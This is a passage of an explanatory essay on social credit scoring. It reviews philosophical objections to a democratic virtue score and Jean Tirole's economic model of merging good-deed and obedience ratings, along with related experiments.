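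Chinese police technology is already moving in that direction, separately from the points lists. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from Guizhou Normal University for a system that would predict "social governance incidents" from reports about people's personality traits, long-term emotional states and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent doesn't specify how data on those influences would be collected. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* reports that a university in Chongqing has designed another system for petitioners. Cameras and sound sensors in public offices would look for signs of intense emotion and alert the police. It isn't clear how many of these systems will be built.

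## A proposal for a democratic score of citizens' virtue, and the objections to it

Officials wrote Meritown's list of good and bad deeds, so an obvious remedy would be to let the residents write it. In Verfassungsblog's *Rewarding Virtuous Citizens* (2019), the philosopher Jens van 't Klooster argued that a well-designed social credit system, with rules that citizens worked out through democratic deliberation, could make Western capitalist societies more just.

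His essay and one by Wessel Reijers, a philosopher of technology, opened an online symposium run from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. Reijers argued that such systems undermine virtue and promote dictatorial rule. EUI's *The Chinese Social Credit System* contains both essays, and *A Dystopian Future* (Orgad and Reijers, 2019) collects them with the thirteen that followed.

One of those was a correction from Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale and doubted that China's system matched Reijers's description. So the two sides were mostly arguing about an institution nobody had built. Their arguments are still useful because they address whether a general score would be acceptable even if its designers got everything right.

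### Markets don't reward virtue either

In Van 't Klooster's system, a central body rates how virtuous each citizen is, using traits that others can observe, and rules reward people with high ratings and punish people with low ones. He distinguishes this from ordinary punishment, which responds to a single act, as when a man loses the right to fly for walking into the cockpit during a flight. In a social credit system, the act lowers his rating, and the rating limits what he can do. A rating can therefore include conduct that is neither illegal nor wrong, such as parking, divorcing or clipping one's nails on public transport. But it's hard to see why a scheme for rewarding virtue should lower someone's rating for conduct that wasn't wrong, such as a divorce.

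He begins his case with three complaints about markets. Markets shape how people behave mostly by paying them for anticipating prices well. They don't reward virtue in proportion, even when they do reward it, and people who work diligently all their lives are rarely the best rewarded. How well someone does also tends to depend more on what their parents did than on what they did themselves.

Political philosophers know all this, but van 't Klooster points out that they mostly don't judge markets by whether the virtuous come out ahead. He names John Rawls and Elizabeth Anderson on the moderate left and Friedrich Hayek on the right, who disagree about justice but all ask whether a market's outcomes are justifiable. Rawls's difference principle, for instance, permits inequalities that bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Van 't Klooster says a social credit system seems to do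 fine by that sort of standard.

He then claims a score could improve on the market in all three respects. Citizens could decide together what merits reward, and anything they could reliably measure might count. They could set rewards in proportion to social virtue, and they could use the ratings to predict how people will behave as well as to reward past behaviour.

This is a neat argument. Critics who think institutions needn't reward virtue can't complain that a score does it badly, and anyone who thinks institutions should reward it has to admit that a good score might do so better than the market.

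The first half is weaker than it looks, though. A scheme that needn't reward virtue still needs some other justification, and under the difference principle it would have to be shown to help the worst off, which Van 't Klooster doesn't do. The sanitation workers in Longshan had scores that stayed near zero because they lacked connections, which is a reason to doubt that such a scheme would help the worst off.

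The second half depends on the three improvements, and it is unclear what "in proportion to virtue" means. Suppose a town pays every resident a bonus in proportion to their points, and Ana has earned 50 points while Ben has earned none. If everybody starts with 1,000 points, Ana's bonus is 5% bigger than Ben's. If everybody starts with 100, it is 50% bigger, even though their deeds and the gap between their scores are the same. Proportions make sense for length because length has a zero, but nobody has said where zero virtue lies. Van 't Klooster could settle for a weaker rule, that a better person never gets less than a worse one. That rule only requires ranking people, but those who disagree about how to order family care, volunteering and paid bills won't agree on that ranking either.

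A score that forecasts behaviour creates a different problem, because people don't normally deserve a reward for good deeds they haven't done yet. Dumbrava, in *The Citizen, the Tyrant, and the Tyranny of Patterns*, describes two sources for such forecasts. One is the person's own past. A court may strike a conviction from someone's record, but data about their birthplace, schooling and social background remain. The other is the past of people who resemble them statistically. Ana could lose points because residents like her tend to pay late, even in a year when she paid every bill on time. Van 't Klooster complained that markets make people's prospects depend on their parents, and a predictive score could easily do the same.

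### Acting well for the sake of the points

Reijers objects that even a well-designed score could not make anyone virtuous. He worries about a score that combines many kinds of behaviour into a judgement of who somebody is as a citizen, rather than, say, as a taxi passenger.

Reijers takes his first argument from Aristotle, who held that people act for three ultimate goods: pleasure, honour and *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. Pleasure depends on something outside the act, such as food, and honour depends on the approval of others. Virtue aims at *eudaimonia*, and on Reijers's reading a virtuous act achieves its aim as it is performed, so someone who acts courageously has already attained courage. A resident who cleans the neighbourhood to get its highest score is pursuing honour, and one who does it for a discount is pursuing pleasure. Reijers concludes that neither is exercising civic virtue.

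Taken strictly, this argument would also count against nurses' salaries and firefighters' medals. A reward doesn't show that anyone acted for it, since a neighbour who has always volunteered out of kindness will collect the points too. Aristotle is also hard to cite in support of the argument. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, and that lawgivers make citizens good by training their habits. A defender of the score could say that it trains habits in this way. Ana starts volunteering for the points, gets to know the people she helps, and after a year would go even without them.

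In a lecture five years later, Reijers (2024) restated the objection as one about pursuing external instead of internal goods. The terms come from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which describes a child who plays chess for sweets. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that he will come to care about the game. The story partly supports the defender, since the sweets got the child to play. But a parent can stop giving sweets once the child likes chess, whereas a civic score would continue for life, so nobody would find out what Ana would do without it.

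The best-known evidence that rewards and penalties can displace good motives comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's "A Fine Is a Price" (2000). When day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have taken the fine as a price for extra care and stopped feeling bad about being late. Incentives don't always backfire like this. In *Science* in 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for blood donors and found that the rewards nearly always increased donations. A hospital might reasonably be satisfied with that result, but Reijers wouldn't be, because an increase in donations doesn't show that anyone has become more generous.

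Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, legal scholars who contributed to Orgad and Reijers's collection, make an argument that I think is better than the one from Aristotle.

They accept that a score may lead people to behave well. But they worry that moral choice involves facing a conflict between what is right and what suits oneself, and that a score covering everything removes this conflict by rewarding people for doing what is right. The objection doesn't assume that anyone's motives are pure, but it does assume that the score is pervasive, so it has little force against a scheme that gives volunteers a free swim.

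### A list can't anticipate the best acts

Reijers's second argument comes from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). On his reading of Arendt, a citizen who acts virtuously in public sets herself apart, in a way others may not have expected. A scoring body has to list in advance the behaviour it will reward, and it can list only what it expects and can measure. It can list giving money to charity, but a donor who does what is listed hasn't distinguished herself. Reijers concludes that scoring promotes conformity and harms civic virtue.

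A nurse who tells a newspaper that her hospital is hiding deaths may be doing the bravest thing anyone in the city does that year, but the only relevant entry on the list might be a penalty for breaching confidentiality. Officials could add a reward for whistleblowing afterwards, but the next brave act will probably be something else that the list doesn't cover.

Still, most good conduct is ordinary. A town where everybody pays their bills and visits the sick would be a good place to live, even if nobody ever did anything surprising. Lagioia and Sartor also note that a score can encourage excellence when it measures something with no upper limit, such as school results, though only excellence by established criteria. So Arendt's argument works best against a score meant to measure civic virtue as a whole, because the whole includes acts nobody has thought of yet.

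Romele, in *An Illusion of Western Democracies*, rejects the ideal behind both of Reijers's arguments. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, he denies that anyone acts disinterestedly. People follow the implicit rules of social games that they believe are worth playing, and a virtuous person is one who plays well. Admiring those who stand out is a rule of the Western liberal game, while the Chinese system favours social convention. Romele still considers the Chinese system unfair. He says it rests on domination and exclusion, and complains that it gives no extra credit to people from disadvantaged groups who act well.

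Romele also finds a European precedent in Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century jurist who wanted to revive the Roman censor, an official who dealt with conduct too trivial for the law. The censor downgraded people rather than punishing them, and his power lay largely in shaming them. In Rome, as Romele concedes, the censor was separate from the lawmaker, but in China the two roles have merged.

Romele is probably right that nobody acts from perfectly pure motives, but his own account is compatible with Reijers's worry. He says that someone absorbed in a social game forgets that it is a game, and a resident who checks her points every evening can hardly forget that.

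### Nobody knows enough to judge desert

In Verfassungsblog's *Seeing Like an Authoritarian State* (2019), the legal scholar Cristie Ford thinks van 't Klooster is wrong to compare markets with a central state body that rates everyone's virtue. She agrees that capitalist societies do badly at giving people what they morally deserve, but says that a market is a mechanism for exchange and nobody set it up to allocate moral desert. She adds that the market is decentralised and that no one has so far managed to corner it.

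Ford tries to imagine a decent version of the score. It would have to exempt a woman who divorced a violent husband, homeless people who sleep under bridges, old people who can no longer work, and dissidents. Everyone would need reasons for their rating, impartial judges and a right of appeal. She doubts that any state willing to grant all this would want a general score. She also points to Western welfare offices, which have long asked claimants invasive questions about their private lives and often treated the poor with contempt.

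Van 't Klooster could answer that markets make people's lives better or worse, whatever the purpose of markets. That's true, but a cleaner on low pay can correctly tell herself that her wage isn't a judgment of her character, and she couldn't say the same of a low virtue rating.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek treats the difference between the value of what people do for others and their merit as very important. By merit he means the praiseworthiness of conduct, which is narrower than whatever a scheme rewards and closer to what makes someone morally deserving. A fine voice has value, but its owner may have done little to earn it. Merit in his sense depends on effort rather than results, so an attempt that fails completely can still be highly meritorious.

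His argument against rewarding merit is roughly that we rarely know enough about other people to judge it. We would have to know what someone knew at the time, how skilled and confident she was, her state of mind, how hard the act was for her, and what she could control. Our ignorance of these things is also the main reason for leaving people free to make their own decisions. Anyone who claims to be able to reward merit in general is claiming knowledge that, if they really had it, would undermine the case for freedom.

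Suppose Ana and a neighbour both volunteer for 40 hours. The neighbour is retired and owns a car, while Ana comes by bus straight from a night shift. Their recorded hours are equal, so a town that wanted to reward effort would have to find out about the night shift, the bus, and how tired Ana was. It could instead admit that it rewards hours of volunteering because they are useful. Hayek has no objection to rewarding useful results, but then the number no longer measures Ana's virtue.

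Another contributor to the symposium, Joshua Fairfield, suggested that machine learning might shift the balance between central direction and the decentralised decisions of markets, which would weaken one of Hayek's general assumptions. It might also let a town infer much about Ana's shifts and bus journeys. But to decide how much credit she deserves for going out tired, somebody must judge what she ought to have done with the opportunities she had, and data can't settle that. To collect the data, the town would also have to watch her closely, which for most people would be worse than an inaccurate score.

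Hayek thought that even a successful attempt to reward people for merit would be unpleasant, because failure is harder to bear when everybody believes that high rewards prove merit than when everybody knows that luck matters. He allows firms and other organisations to promote people on their managers' view of their merit, provided that many organisations compete and nobody imposes a "single comprehensive scale of merit" on society. Van 't Klooster's proposal, a central rating of every citizen's virtue, is hard to distinguish from such a scale. Van 't Klooster is right that Hayek did not require markets to reward virtue, but Hayek took that position because he thought a society that rewarded virtue would be the opposite of a free one.

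### Rawls on earning a reward without deserving it

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) reached a similar conclusion without relying on ignorance. He distinguishes moral desert from legitimate expectations. If a just institution announces that it will give something to people who do certain things, those who do them are entitled to it. Their entitlement comes from the announced rules and isn't proportional to their intrinsic worth. If Ana's town has promised a free swim for 40 hours of volunteering, it owes her the swim, whatever sort of person she is.

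Rawls gives several reasons for keeping desert out of the principles for distributing income and wealth. Wages depend on supply and demand, and nobody thinks a singer becomes less deserving when her voice goes. Effort is also a flawed basis, because people's willingness to make an effort depends partly on abilities and alternatives they did nothing to earn. He also argues that a morally good person is one who wants to act on principles of justice, so we need those principles before we can say who is good. Organising society to reward desert would be "like having the institution of property in order to punish thieves".

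*Legitimate expectations* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, counts this among the most radical features of Rawls's theory. Many people reject it, including Thomas Mulligan, who wants a state that gives people what they deserve. Someone might also ask why the state may punish bad conduct but not reward good conduct. Rawls answers that criminal law and higher pay serve different purposes. Criminal law upholds basic duties not to injure others or take their liberty and property, and everyone would prefer that nobody broke it. Higher pay covers the costs of training and attracts people to work where others need them.

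Rawls's argument concerns the basic structure of society, so it doesn't rule out a mayor giving a medal to someone who pulled a child out of a river. But it counts against the second half of van 't Klooster's argument, that rewarding virtue makes a society more just. If Rawls is right, rewarding virtue doesn't do this even when the ratings are accurate.

### May a state promote good lives?

Other critics would object even if officials could judge everybody's character perfectly. They hold that the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life, and a virtue score has to favour some over others.

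In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that thoughtful people who share the same evidence go on disagreeing about how to live for several reasons, which he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people have different experiences of life. Since none of these is a sign of stupidity or selfishness, he expected the disagreement to last as long as people were free. He concluded that citizens should settle at least the most basic political questions on terms that all of them could reasonably accept. A virtue score that affected citizens' housing or work would be hard to justify in this way, because it would have to follow one of the disputed views of how to live.

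Perfectionists would let the state take sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) tests the disagreement by supposing that the state's view is correct. On that assumption, Ben really does live better than Ana, whose view of life is mistaken but reasonable. On one account of respect, the state wrongs Ana if it disparages convictions that are part of her identity and her search for meaning. On the other, respecting her means respecting her capacity to reason, which the state does by offering her good arguments for its view. The entry doesn't settle which account is right.

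A points scheme does poorly even on the account that suits perfectionists, because cheaper heating gives Ana a motive to volunteer but no reason to think volunteering is good.

Joseph Raz, whose test for incommensurable options counted against Meritown's sums, was the most influential liberal to defend perfectionism. His former student Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz joined two traditions that most people had thought opposed. Raz valued autonomy, but thought it made a life better only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile. He concluded that the state should ensure that people have a good range of worthwhile options, and may discourage worthless ones. He feared that a strictly neutral state would let much of a country's culture die out. He also thought the state should use coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to oneself.

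This is a serious challenge to neutrality, but it gives van 't Klooster less support than he might hope. Raz's state can fund an orchestra without recording who attends. It supports activities and lets people choose among them, whereas a social credit system grades the people. Most of Raz's successors go no further. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends a version of perfectionism that relies on indirect coercion, but losing a flat because of a lower rating is fairly direct.

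Perfectionists who believe in many incompatible good lives can accept a limited kind of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle under which the state stays neutral between ideals that have followers in the society and can't be ranked by reason. If a life of family care and a life of public campaigning are two such ideals, a single score that ranks one above the other breaks the principle. The state could still give low marks to lives that really are worthless, but few people want a points system that identifies only those.

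### Moral truth and the right to impose it

People who dislike social scoring often ask who is to say what a good person is. They may mean that there is no fact about what good conduct is, or that no authority has the right to impose its view of good conduct on others. Someone can accept either claim without the other.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. John Locke was one, and he also thought there was a true religion, but in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) he denied that rulers may enforce it. He argued that force can't produce sincere belief, and that because the world's rulers disagree about religion, most people whose rulers forced a faith on them would get the wrong one. Similarly, a realist can believe that Ben is a better person than Ana, and that the town hall knows it, and still deny that the town hall has any right to score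 them.

A moral relativist thinks that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of some society or person. As Bernard Williams explained in *Morality* (1972), it doesn't follow that nobody should impose their standards on anyone else. "Nobody should impose their standards" is itself a moral claim, and the relativist who makes it seems to intend it for every society, which her own theory rules out. If a society's standards favour imposing its way of life, then imposing it is right relative to those standards. Mussolini drew a similar conclusion in a 1921 article on relativism and fascism, arguing that if all ideologies are equally fictions, anyone may make up his own and try to enforce it.

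A relativist can be tolerant if tolerance is among her standards. But relativism also removes one of the better objections to a score. Critics of Meritown say that the officials were wrong to let 250 or 300 hours of volunteering offset family abuse. If "wrong" only means "contrary to our standards", the officials can reply that the rule fits their own standards.

Critics of scoring don't need to deny that there are moral facts, and their case is usually stronger if they don't. Persistent moral disagreement makes it less likely that a particular committee has found those facts, but it doesn't show that there are none, just as disagreement among historians about an event doesn't show that it never happened.

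### What a vote can and can't settle

Van 't Klooster proposes that citizens decide what counts as a better person. This would be an improvement on a list that officials write for themselves. Residents who discussed the list in public would probably have asked why petitioning was a severe offence, but some of them would still be outvoted.

Dumbrava thinks that if citizens vote for a minimal idea of good citizenship that nearly everyone accepts, the score will do very little, and that if they vote for a more demanding one, they put some people's views above others', even if they do so democratically. Suppose 51% of Ana's town want to give 1 point for every 10 hours of volunteering and 49% want to give 5. The majority wins, Ana scores −6, and the 49% live under a scale they consider unfair.

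People lose votes all the time and accept the result. If Ana wanted the pool to open on Sundays and most residents didn't, she has no great grievance, because the vote counted her as an equal and she may win next year. In a vote on virtue, the majority uses the same equal procedure to decide which residents count as worse than others, and having an equal say in that is unlikely to console her. Hayek accepted majority rule as a way to decide what the law will be, but denied that something is good because a majority wants it. He also thought nobody should have the power to do some things, however many people voted for them.

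One could object that a convicted thief has also been outvoted, since the majority made the law against theft and condemns him under it. But if he owns anything, he has reason to want that law himself. His conviction also concerns one act that a court has examined, and leaves open whether he is a good father or a loyal friend.

There may not even be a majority view to impose. Suppose a town splits into three equal groups, which rank the importance of three criteria like this:

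| | Most important | Second | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Volunteering | Paying bills | Family care |
| Second group | Paying bills | Family care | Volunteering |
| Third group | Family care | Volunteering | Paying bills |

Two thirds of the town put volunteering above paying bills, two thirds put paying bills above family care, and two thirds put family care above volunteering. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. If the council first holds a vote between volunteering and bills, and then another between the winner and family care, family care wins. If it starts with bills and family care, volunteering wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the town's idea of a good resident. Deliberation may bring people's views close enough together to avoid this, but it isn't guaranteed to.

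Van 't Klooster recognises other dangers, including surveillance, secret rules and the lack of appeals in China, but thinks these are faults of the surrounding political institutions rather than of social credit itself. A reader called Felix replied under his Verfassungsblog essay that political institutions change, and a future government would inherit the score. Van 't Klooster agreed that there were risks and that the size of the benefits was hard to predict, and repeated his three advantages.

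### Which scores the objections rule out

None of these arguments rules out all scoring of people. Reijers himself says that scoring someone only as a road user is less of a problem, and penalty points on a driving licence show why. Nobody claims that the points make drivers virtuous, so it doesn't matter if people stop at red lights only to keep their licences. Everyone wants drivers to conform to the rules at a junction. The police can establish that a driver ran a red light without knowing how hard the driver was trying. People with very different ideas of a good life can all accept that running a red light endangers others.

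Hayek's argument about knowledge applies to every score that claims to measure how much people morally deserve, whoever runs it. The argument about motives also applies, but only in the sense that no record of good deeds shows why people did them. A company that sold landlords a general rating of people's character would face both of these objections, but not Ford's argument or the neutrality argument, which concern only states. If enough landlords and employers bought the rating, it could become a single scale of merit without any government imposing it.

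Other objections depend on the score's design. Dumbrava's worry about judging you from data on people who resemble you applies to predictions, but not to a plain count of hours. Complaints about secrecy and appeals apply to badly run scores, and a town can fix those problems.

At the end of the 2019 symposium, Liav Orgad, a legal scholar who organised it with Reijers, wrote that the case against social credit was "not a matter of principle, but degree", and that the challenge was to design a democratic version. Orgad and Reijers (2021) are more wary in *How to Make the Perfect Citizen*. They compare Chinese and Western systems by scope, by who has authority over them, and by whether the country is a democracy. They also describe a new form of rule, "cybernetic citizenship", in which authorities collect data on citizens, rate them, and use rewards and sanctions to steer their future behaviour.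 They think this treats people as means to public goals, contrary to Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves, and warn that similar patterns are spreading in liberal democracies. In *The rise of cybernetic citizenship*, Reijers, Orgad and de Filippi (2022) argue that cybernetic citizenship turns civic virtue from excellence into effectiveness.

In *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit* (2022), the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer replied to the 2021 article that all societies try to perfect their citizens, and that liberal ones leave the job to religion and the market. He may be right, but it matters who does the job. Someone who falls out with a church or an employer can usually find another, but a state's rating of its citizens is much harder to escape.

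Some European cities already run schemes closer to a democratic version, such as Orgad's example of CityPoints in Cascais, Portugal. In such schemes, residents choose good deeds from a municipal catalogue, such as voting, helping elderly people or taking a first-aid course, and exchange their points for benefits such as bus travel or tickets to cultural events. The city doesn't need to claim that it is measuring anyone's virtue. If nobody has to join and nobody loses points, most of the objections to van 't Klooster's proposal become fairly mild. They get stronger when the benefits include cheaper municipal housing, which Orgad also lists, because people who need a home can't easily ignore the scheme.

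## An economic model of a score that rewards both good deeds and obedience

Officials who score virtue may want better citizens, but they may also want obedient ones, as Meritown's penalties for petitioning suggest. In *Digital Dystopia* (2021), the French economist Jean Tirole models what happens when a government combines both aims in one rating. He describes the paper as "an exercise in (social) science fiction" and doesn't claim that any government has reached the outcomes he warns about.

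### Doing good for the sake of reputation

The model starts with a score that records only good deeds. Each person decides whether to do something that takes effort and helps somebody else, such as driving a neighbour to hospital. Tirole writes the payoff to person *i* as

uᵢ = (vᵢe − c)aᵢ + μv̂ᵢ(Iᵢⱼ) + νv̂ᵢ(Iᵢ)

The symbols mean the following:

- aᵢ is 1 if she does the good deed and 0 if she doesn't.
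- e is the benefit to other people, and c is what the deed costs her.
- vᵢ is her intrinsic motivation to do good, a number between 0 and 1. Only she knows it.
- v̂ᵢ is other people's estimate of vᵢ. They base it on what they know, which is Iᵢⱼ for person *j*, who has dealt with her directly, and Iᵢ for strangers she will meet later.
- μ is how much she cares about her reputation with people she has lasting ties to, and ν is how much she cares about it with strangers.

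Without a score, only person *j* finds out about the deed. A score tells strangers too, so people have more reputation at stake. In both cases, people with v above some cutoff v* do the deed and the rest don't. The cutoff solves

v*e − c + φΔ(v*) = 0

where φ is μ without a score and μ + ν with one. Δ(v*) is the average motivation of those who act minus the average motivation of those who don't, so it measures how much better one looks for having acted.

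To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose motivation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Δ equal to ½ wherever the cutoff falls. Let the deed cost 4, and let μ and ν both be 4. The reputation from a good deed is then worth 2 without a score and 4 with one.

| | Deed worth 8 to others | Deed worth 2 to others |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts without a score | Everyone with v above 0.25 | Nobody |
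| Who acts with a score | Everyone | Everyone |
| Average change in welfare per extra deed | +5 | −1 |

When the deed is giving someone a lift to hospital, the score leads the least generous quarter of the population to do it too, and society gains. But the score also leads everyone to do things like wishing a happy birthday to online "friends" they hardly know, one of Tirole's examples, and in that case people are worse off on average.

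People tend to do too little good because they don't take full account of the benefit to others. Competition for esteem has the opposite effect, because one person looks generous only by comparison with others. For the same reason, Tirole leaves esteem out of total welfare. His general result is that people do too little good when the benefit to others, e, is greater than the esteem gained by doing good, φΔ(v*), and too much when it is smaller. Publishing behaviour helps in the first case and does harm in the second.

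He admits that he is simplifying when he treats esteem as a fixed total. A score might help people avoid unreliable partners, which would be a real gain, or it might help a racist landlord choose whom to turn away.

### Adding obedience to the score

Tirole then gives everyone a second decision, b, which is 1 if they comply with what the government wants and 0 if they dissent. The payoff falls by θb, where θ is how much a person dislikes complying. It varies from person to person and is negative for those who like complying. He assumes that people judge one another only on generosity, not politics. The government cares about its citizens' welfare plus γ times the share of them who comply, so a higher γ means a more autocratic government.

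If the government publishes separate records of good deeds and compliance, nobody's political behaviour changes. Strangers look at the first record and ignore the second, so anyone who dislikes complying still dissents. But the government can combine the two, giving a good rating only to people who both do good deeds and comply, and blacklisting everyone else.

In another invented example, a town of 100 residents gives each person 50 points a year for volunteering and 50 for not petitioning. It publishes only whether each person has all 100 points. This year, 60 residents do. Ten others, including Ana, volunteered but also petitioned, so they have 50 points each. The remaining 30, including Carl, neither volunteered nor petitioned, so they also have 50 points each.

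A shopkeeper who wants a helpful assistant checks the ratings of Ana and Carl, who are both on the blacklist. Of the 40 people on it, 10 volunteer, so he thinks each has a 25% chance of being helpful. With separate records for good deeds and obedience, he would have known that Ana was helpful and Carl wasn't.

The shopkeeper turns Ana away because most people with her rating are like Carl, not because he has anything against petitioners. The government gets a petitioner punished without acting against her itself. She can get off the blacklist next year by giving up petitions, which is what the government wanted. If she can't bring herself to do that, she may as well give up volunteering, since it no longer improves her rating.

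In Tirole's main case, the cost of a good deed is at least as high as its benefit, so nobody does one without a reputation to gain. Everyone in Ana's position therefore gives up either dissent or good deeds. When the records are merged, people comply more but do fewer good deeds. Carl benefits, because strangers can't rule out that he is generous but has political objections. That excuse makes a bad rating less shameful, which further weakens the incentive to do good.

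In another version of the model, people choose how much good to do and how far to comply, and the government picks the weight each gets in the score. If generosity and dislike of complying are unrelated, a government that wants only compliance gives it a weight, relative to good deeds, of σᵥ/σ_θ, the spread of people's generosity divided by the spread of their dislike of complying. The weight therefore depends on where the government has most leverage and doesn't measure how much anyone values obedience. At that weight, reputation adds half as much to good deeds as it would if the two were recorded separately.

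### Shunning the dissenter's friends

So far the shopkeeper only has a low opinion of Ana. Tirole then adds a rule that anyone who associates with a dissenter also goes on the blacklist, which leads people to shun dissenters outright.

The population then splits into three groups. "Model citizens" do good deeds, comply, and refuse to associate with dissenters. Dissenters accept their bad rating and lose the model citizens' company. "Compliers" do no good deeds and have a bad rating, but they still comply so that model citizens will keep associating with them.

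How many people comply depends on how many model citizens there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone's company is worth 10. If 60% of people are model citizens, a dissenter loses 6, so anybody without a good rating will comply if their dislike of complying is below 6. If only 20% are model citizens, a dissenter loses 2, so the threshold falls to 2. When people value company highly, the same policy can therefore lead to nobody dissenting or everybody dissenting, depending on what people expect others to do.

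Some churches already work this way. Tirole points out that Jehovah's Witnesses treat spending time with an expelled member as a serious sin. He also cites a case in which the Reformed Mennonite Church excommunicated a man for criticising its excommunication policy.

### When merging works

Governments have more direct ways of dealing with dissent. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who decide how openly to dissent by weighing their desire to speak out against the risk that the authority itself will punish them. Tirole argues, however, that prisons and courts are expensive and that jailing dissidents attracts criticism from abroad. Many organisations can't jail anyone, but they can reward obedience through a ranking. Booking.com's default ranking of hotels, for example, takes into account whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which matters far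 more to Booking.com than to someone looking for a room.

But merging good deeds and obedience into one rating works only if people deal mostly with strangers. Ana's old friends already know that she volunteers, so they learn nothing from her rating, and in a society made up entirely of such ties it would have no power over her. Most people must also be fairly docile. If half the town petitioned, people could infer little about anyone's character from a bad rating.

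The government also needs to be the only one issuing scores. A private company with the same data would leave petitions out of its ratings because its customers want to know who is reliable. Everyone would then use those ratings instead of the government's.

The last condition is that people know how the government calculates the score. If officials could decide ratings case by case, they would be tempted to mark down opponents whatever else they had done. Strangers would learn that a rating showed only who was in favour, and would stop looking at it. Publishing the rules, which critics of scoring often demand as a safeguard, therefore helps make this kind of control effective. The shopkeeper has to know that volunteering counts towards the rating but have no way to find out whether Ana volunteers.

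Even when all this holds, a government merges the two records only if γ is high enough, since merging leads citizens to do fewer good deeds and makes some of them act against their convictions. Tirole shows that a democratic majority could also use this method against a minority's religion or sexual behaviour, so letting citizens vote on the criteria wouldn't prevent it.

### Keeping the records apart

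If people were already doing too little good, merging the two records into one score makes society worse off than publishing them separately. Tirole concludes that scores should leave out whom a person associates with, as well as divisive issues, especially those from which a government, a majority or a platform stands to gain.

A merged score may still be popular. In a society of strangers where nobody did good deeds before, it can make everyone better off than they would be with no score, if it produces enough good deeds. Citizens who compare it with the past may be grateful for it, although separate records would have served them better.

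Survey evidence from China fits the model fairly well. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10. People with little trust in others tended to support it more because they believed it could promote trust. Learning that the system could be used for repression reduced support by 12%.

### What experiments have found

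Experiments have tested parts of the mechanism. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags had participants in Munich play a trust game in groups of four. One player could send another up to 10 units of money, which doubled on the way, and the other decided how much to return. A grade from A to E showed how fairly each player had treated others before. When players knew more about how the scoring worked, they sent 7.92 units on average, compared with 6.41 both under an opaque score and with no score. They also sent about 6.7 units less to a partner with a C than to one with an A, while under the opaque score the difference was about 3.5. This supports the idea that people punish low scorers more readily when they understand the score.

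Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, got a less encouraging result. He assigned participants' scores at random but told them the scores came from a questionnaire. In a game with 1,116 people, players contributed less to a shared pot when they could see one another's scores. In a trust game with 773 students, seeing scores reduced the amount players entrusted to a partner by only about 0.17 of a credit out of ten. The two results needn't conflict, because the Munich players could keep a good grade by behaving well, whereas Genevsky's players couldn't change their scores.

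His third experiment is harder to reconcile with Tirole's model, in which people who have seen someone's good deeds ignore the score. The 557 students saw both other players' scores and how much those players had contributed, yet they still gave low scorers less credit for the same generosity. People learn much less about someone from one round of a game than from a friendship, but the result suggests that a score can affect how people interpret what they have seen for themselves.

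Making good deeds visible can also backfire when only part of someone's life is visible. In the first draft of *Digital Dystopia*, Tirole (2019) argued that people who have proved their generosity in public feel less need to prove it in private. Hong, Tirole and Zhang later tested this in *Moral Licensing* with 179 students in Wuhan, who could give up 20 yuan to provide a sanitation worker with 30 yuan towards lunch. Observers rated the students' generosity, and students with higher ratings earned more money. As more of the decisions became public, students gave less often in both the public and the private ones, and total giving did not rise steadily.

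None of these experiments scored obedience, so they leave the central claim about merging untested.

### Who decided that the good deed was good?

The model does little to address the hardest part of designing a score, which is deciding which deeds are good. The benefit e is always positive and v never falls below zero, so people differ in how much they want to do the good deed but never in whether they think it is good. Hong and colleagues state this assumption and call such behaviour "consensual". The model cannot represent a resident who thinks that unpaid volunteers put cleaners out of work, because for her e would be negative.

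Tirole himself notes that a ruler may care more about jaywalking than about corruption, and that one passenger may call a driver "friendly" while another calls the same driver "talkative". He assumes that people report one another's behaviour truthfully, which is doubtful because connections helped decide who scored well in Longshan.

The line between good deeds and obedience is also an assumption. In one variation, Tirole keeps the equations but lets b stand for a contribution to the public good, such as limiting global warming, and γ for its benefit to society. Merging can now be the right policy, because people who care only about impressing their friends would otherwise contribute nothing. An official who sincerely believed that petitions waste public money could defend Meritown's list in the same way. Answering him requires arguing about whether petitions are good for a city, and the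 equations can't help with that. The advice to leave out divisive issues has a similar gap, since somebody must decide which issues are divisive.

*Safe Spaces*, a later paper by Tirole (2026), models people who disagree about right and wrong. They can join either of two opposing camps or stay out of the argument, and anything a camp member does impresses some people and offends others. If hiding is difficult, many keep quiet about their beliefs. If it is easy, they gather with people who agree with them, and moderates are suspected of being secret extremists. This seems closer to the disputes over what makes a good citizen, but the model contains no act that everyone regards as good, so the designer of a score has nothing uncontroversial to reward.

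## Credit scores: from the lender's view of character to a number

In Tirole's model, a private company that rated people would leave out their politics, because its customers only want to know who is reliable. American credit bureaus have sold this kind of information since the late nineteenth century. Their first agents understood reliability broadly and wanted to know about personal habits such as whether a man drank.

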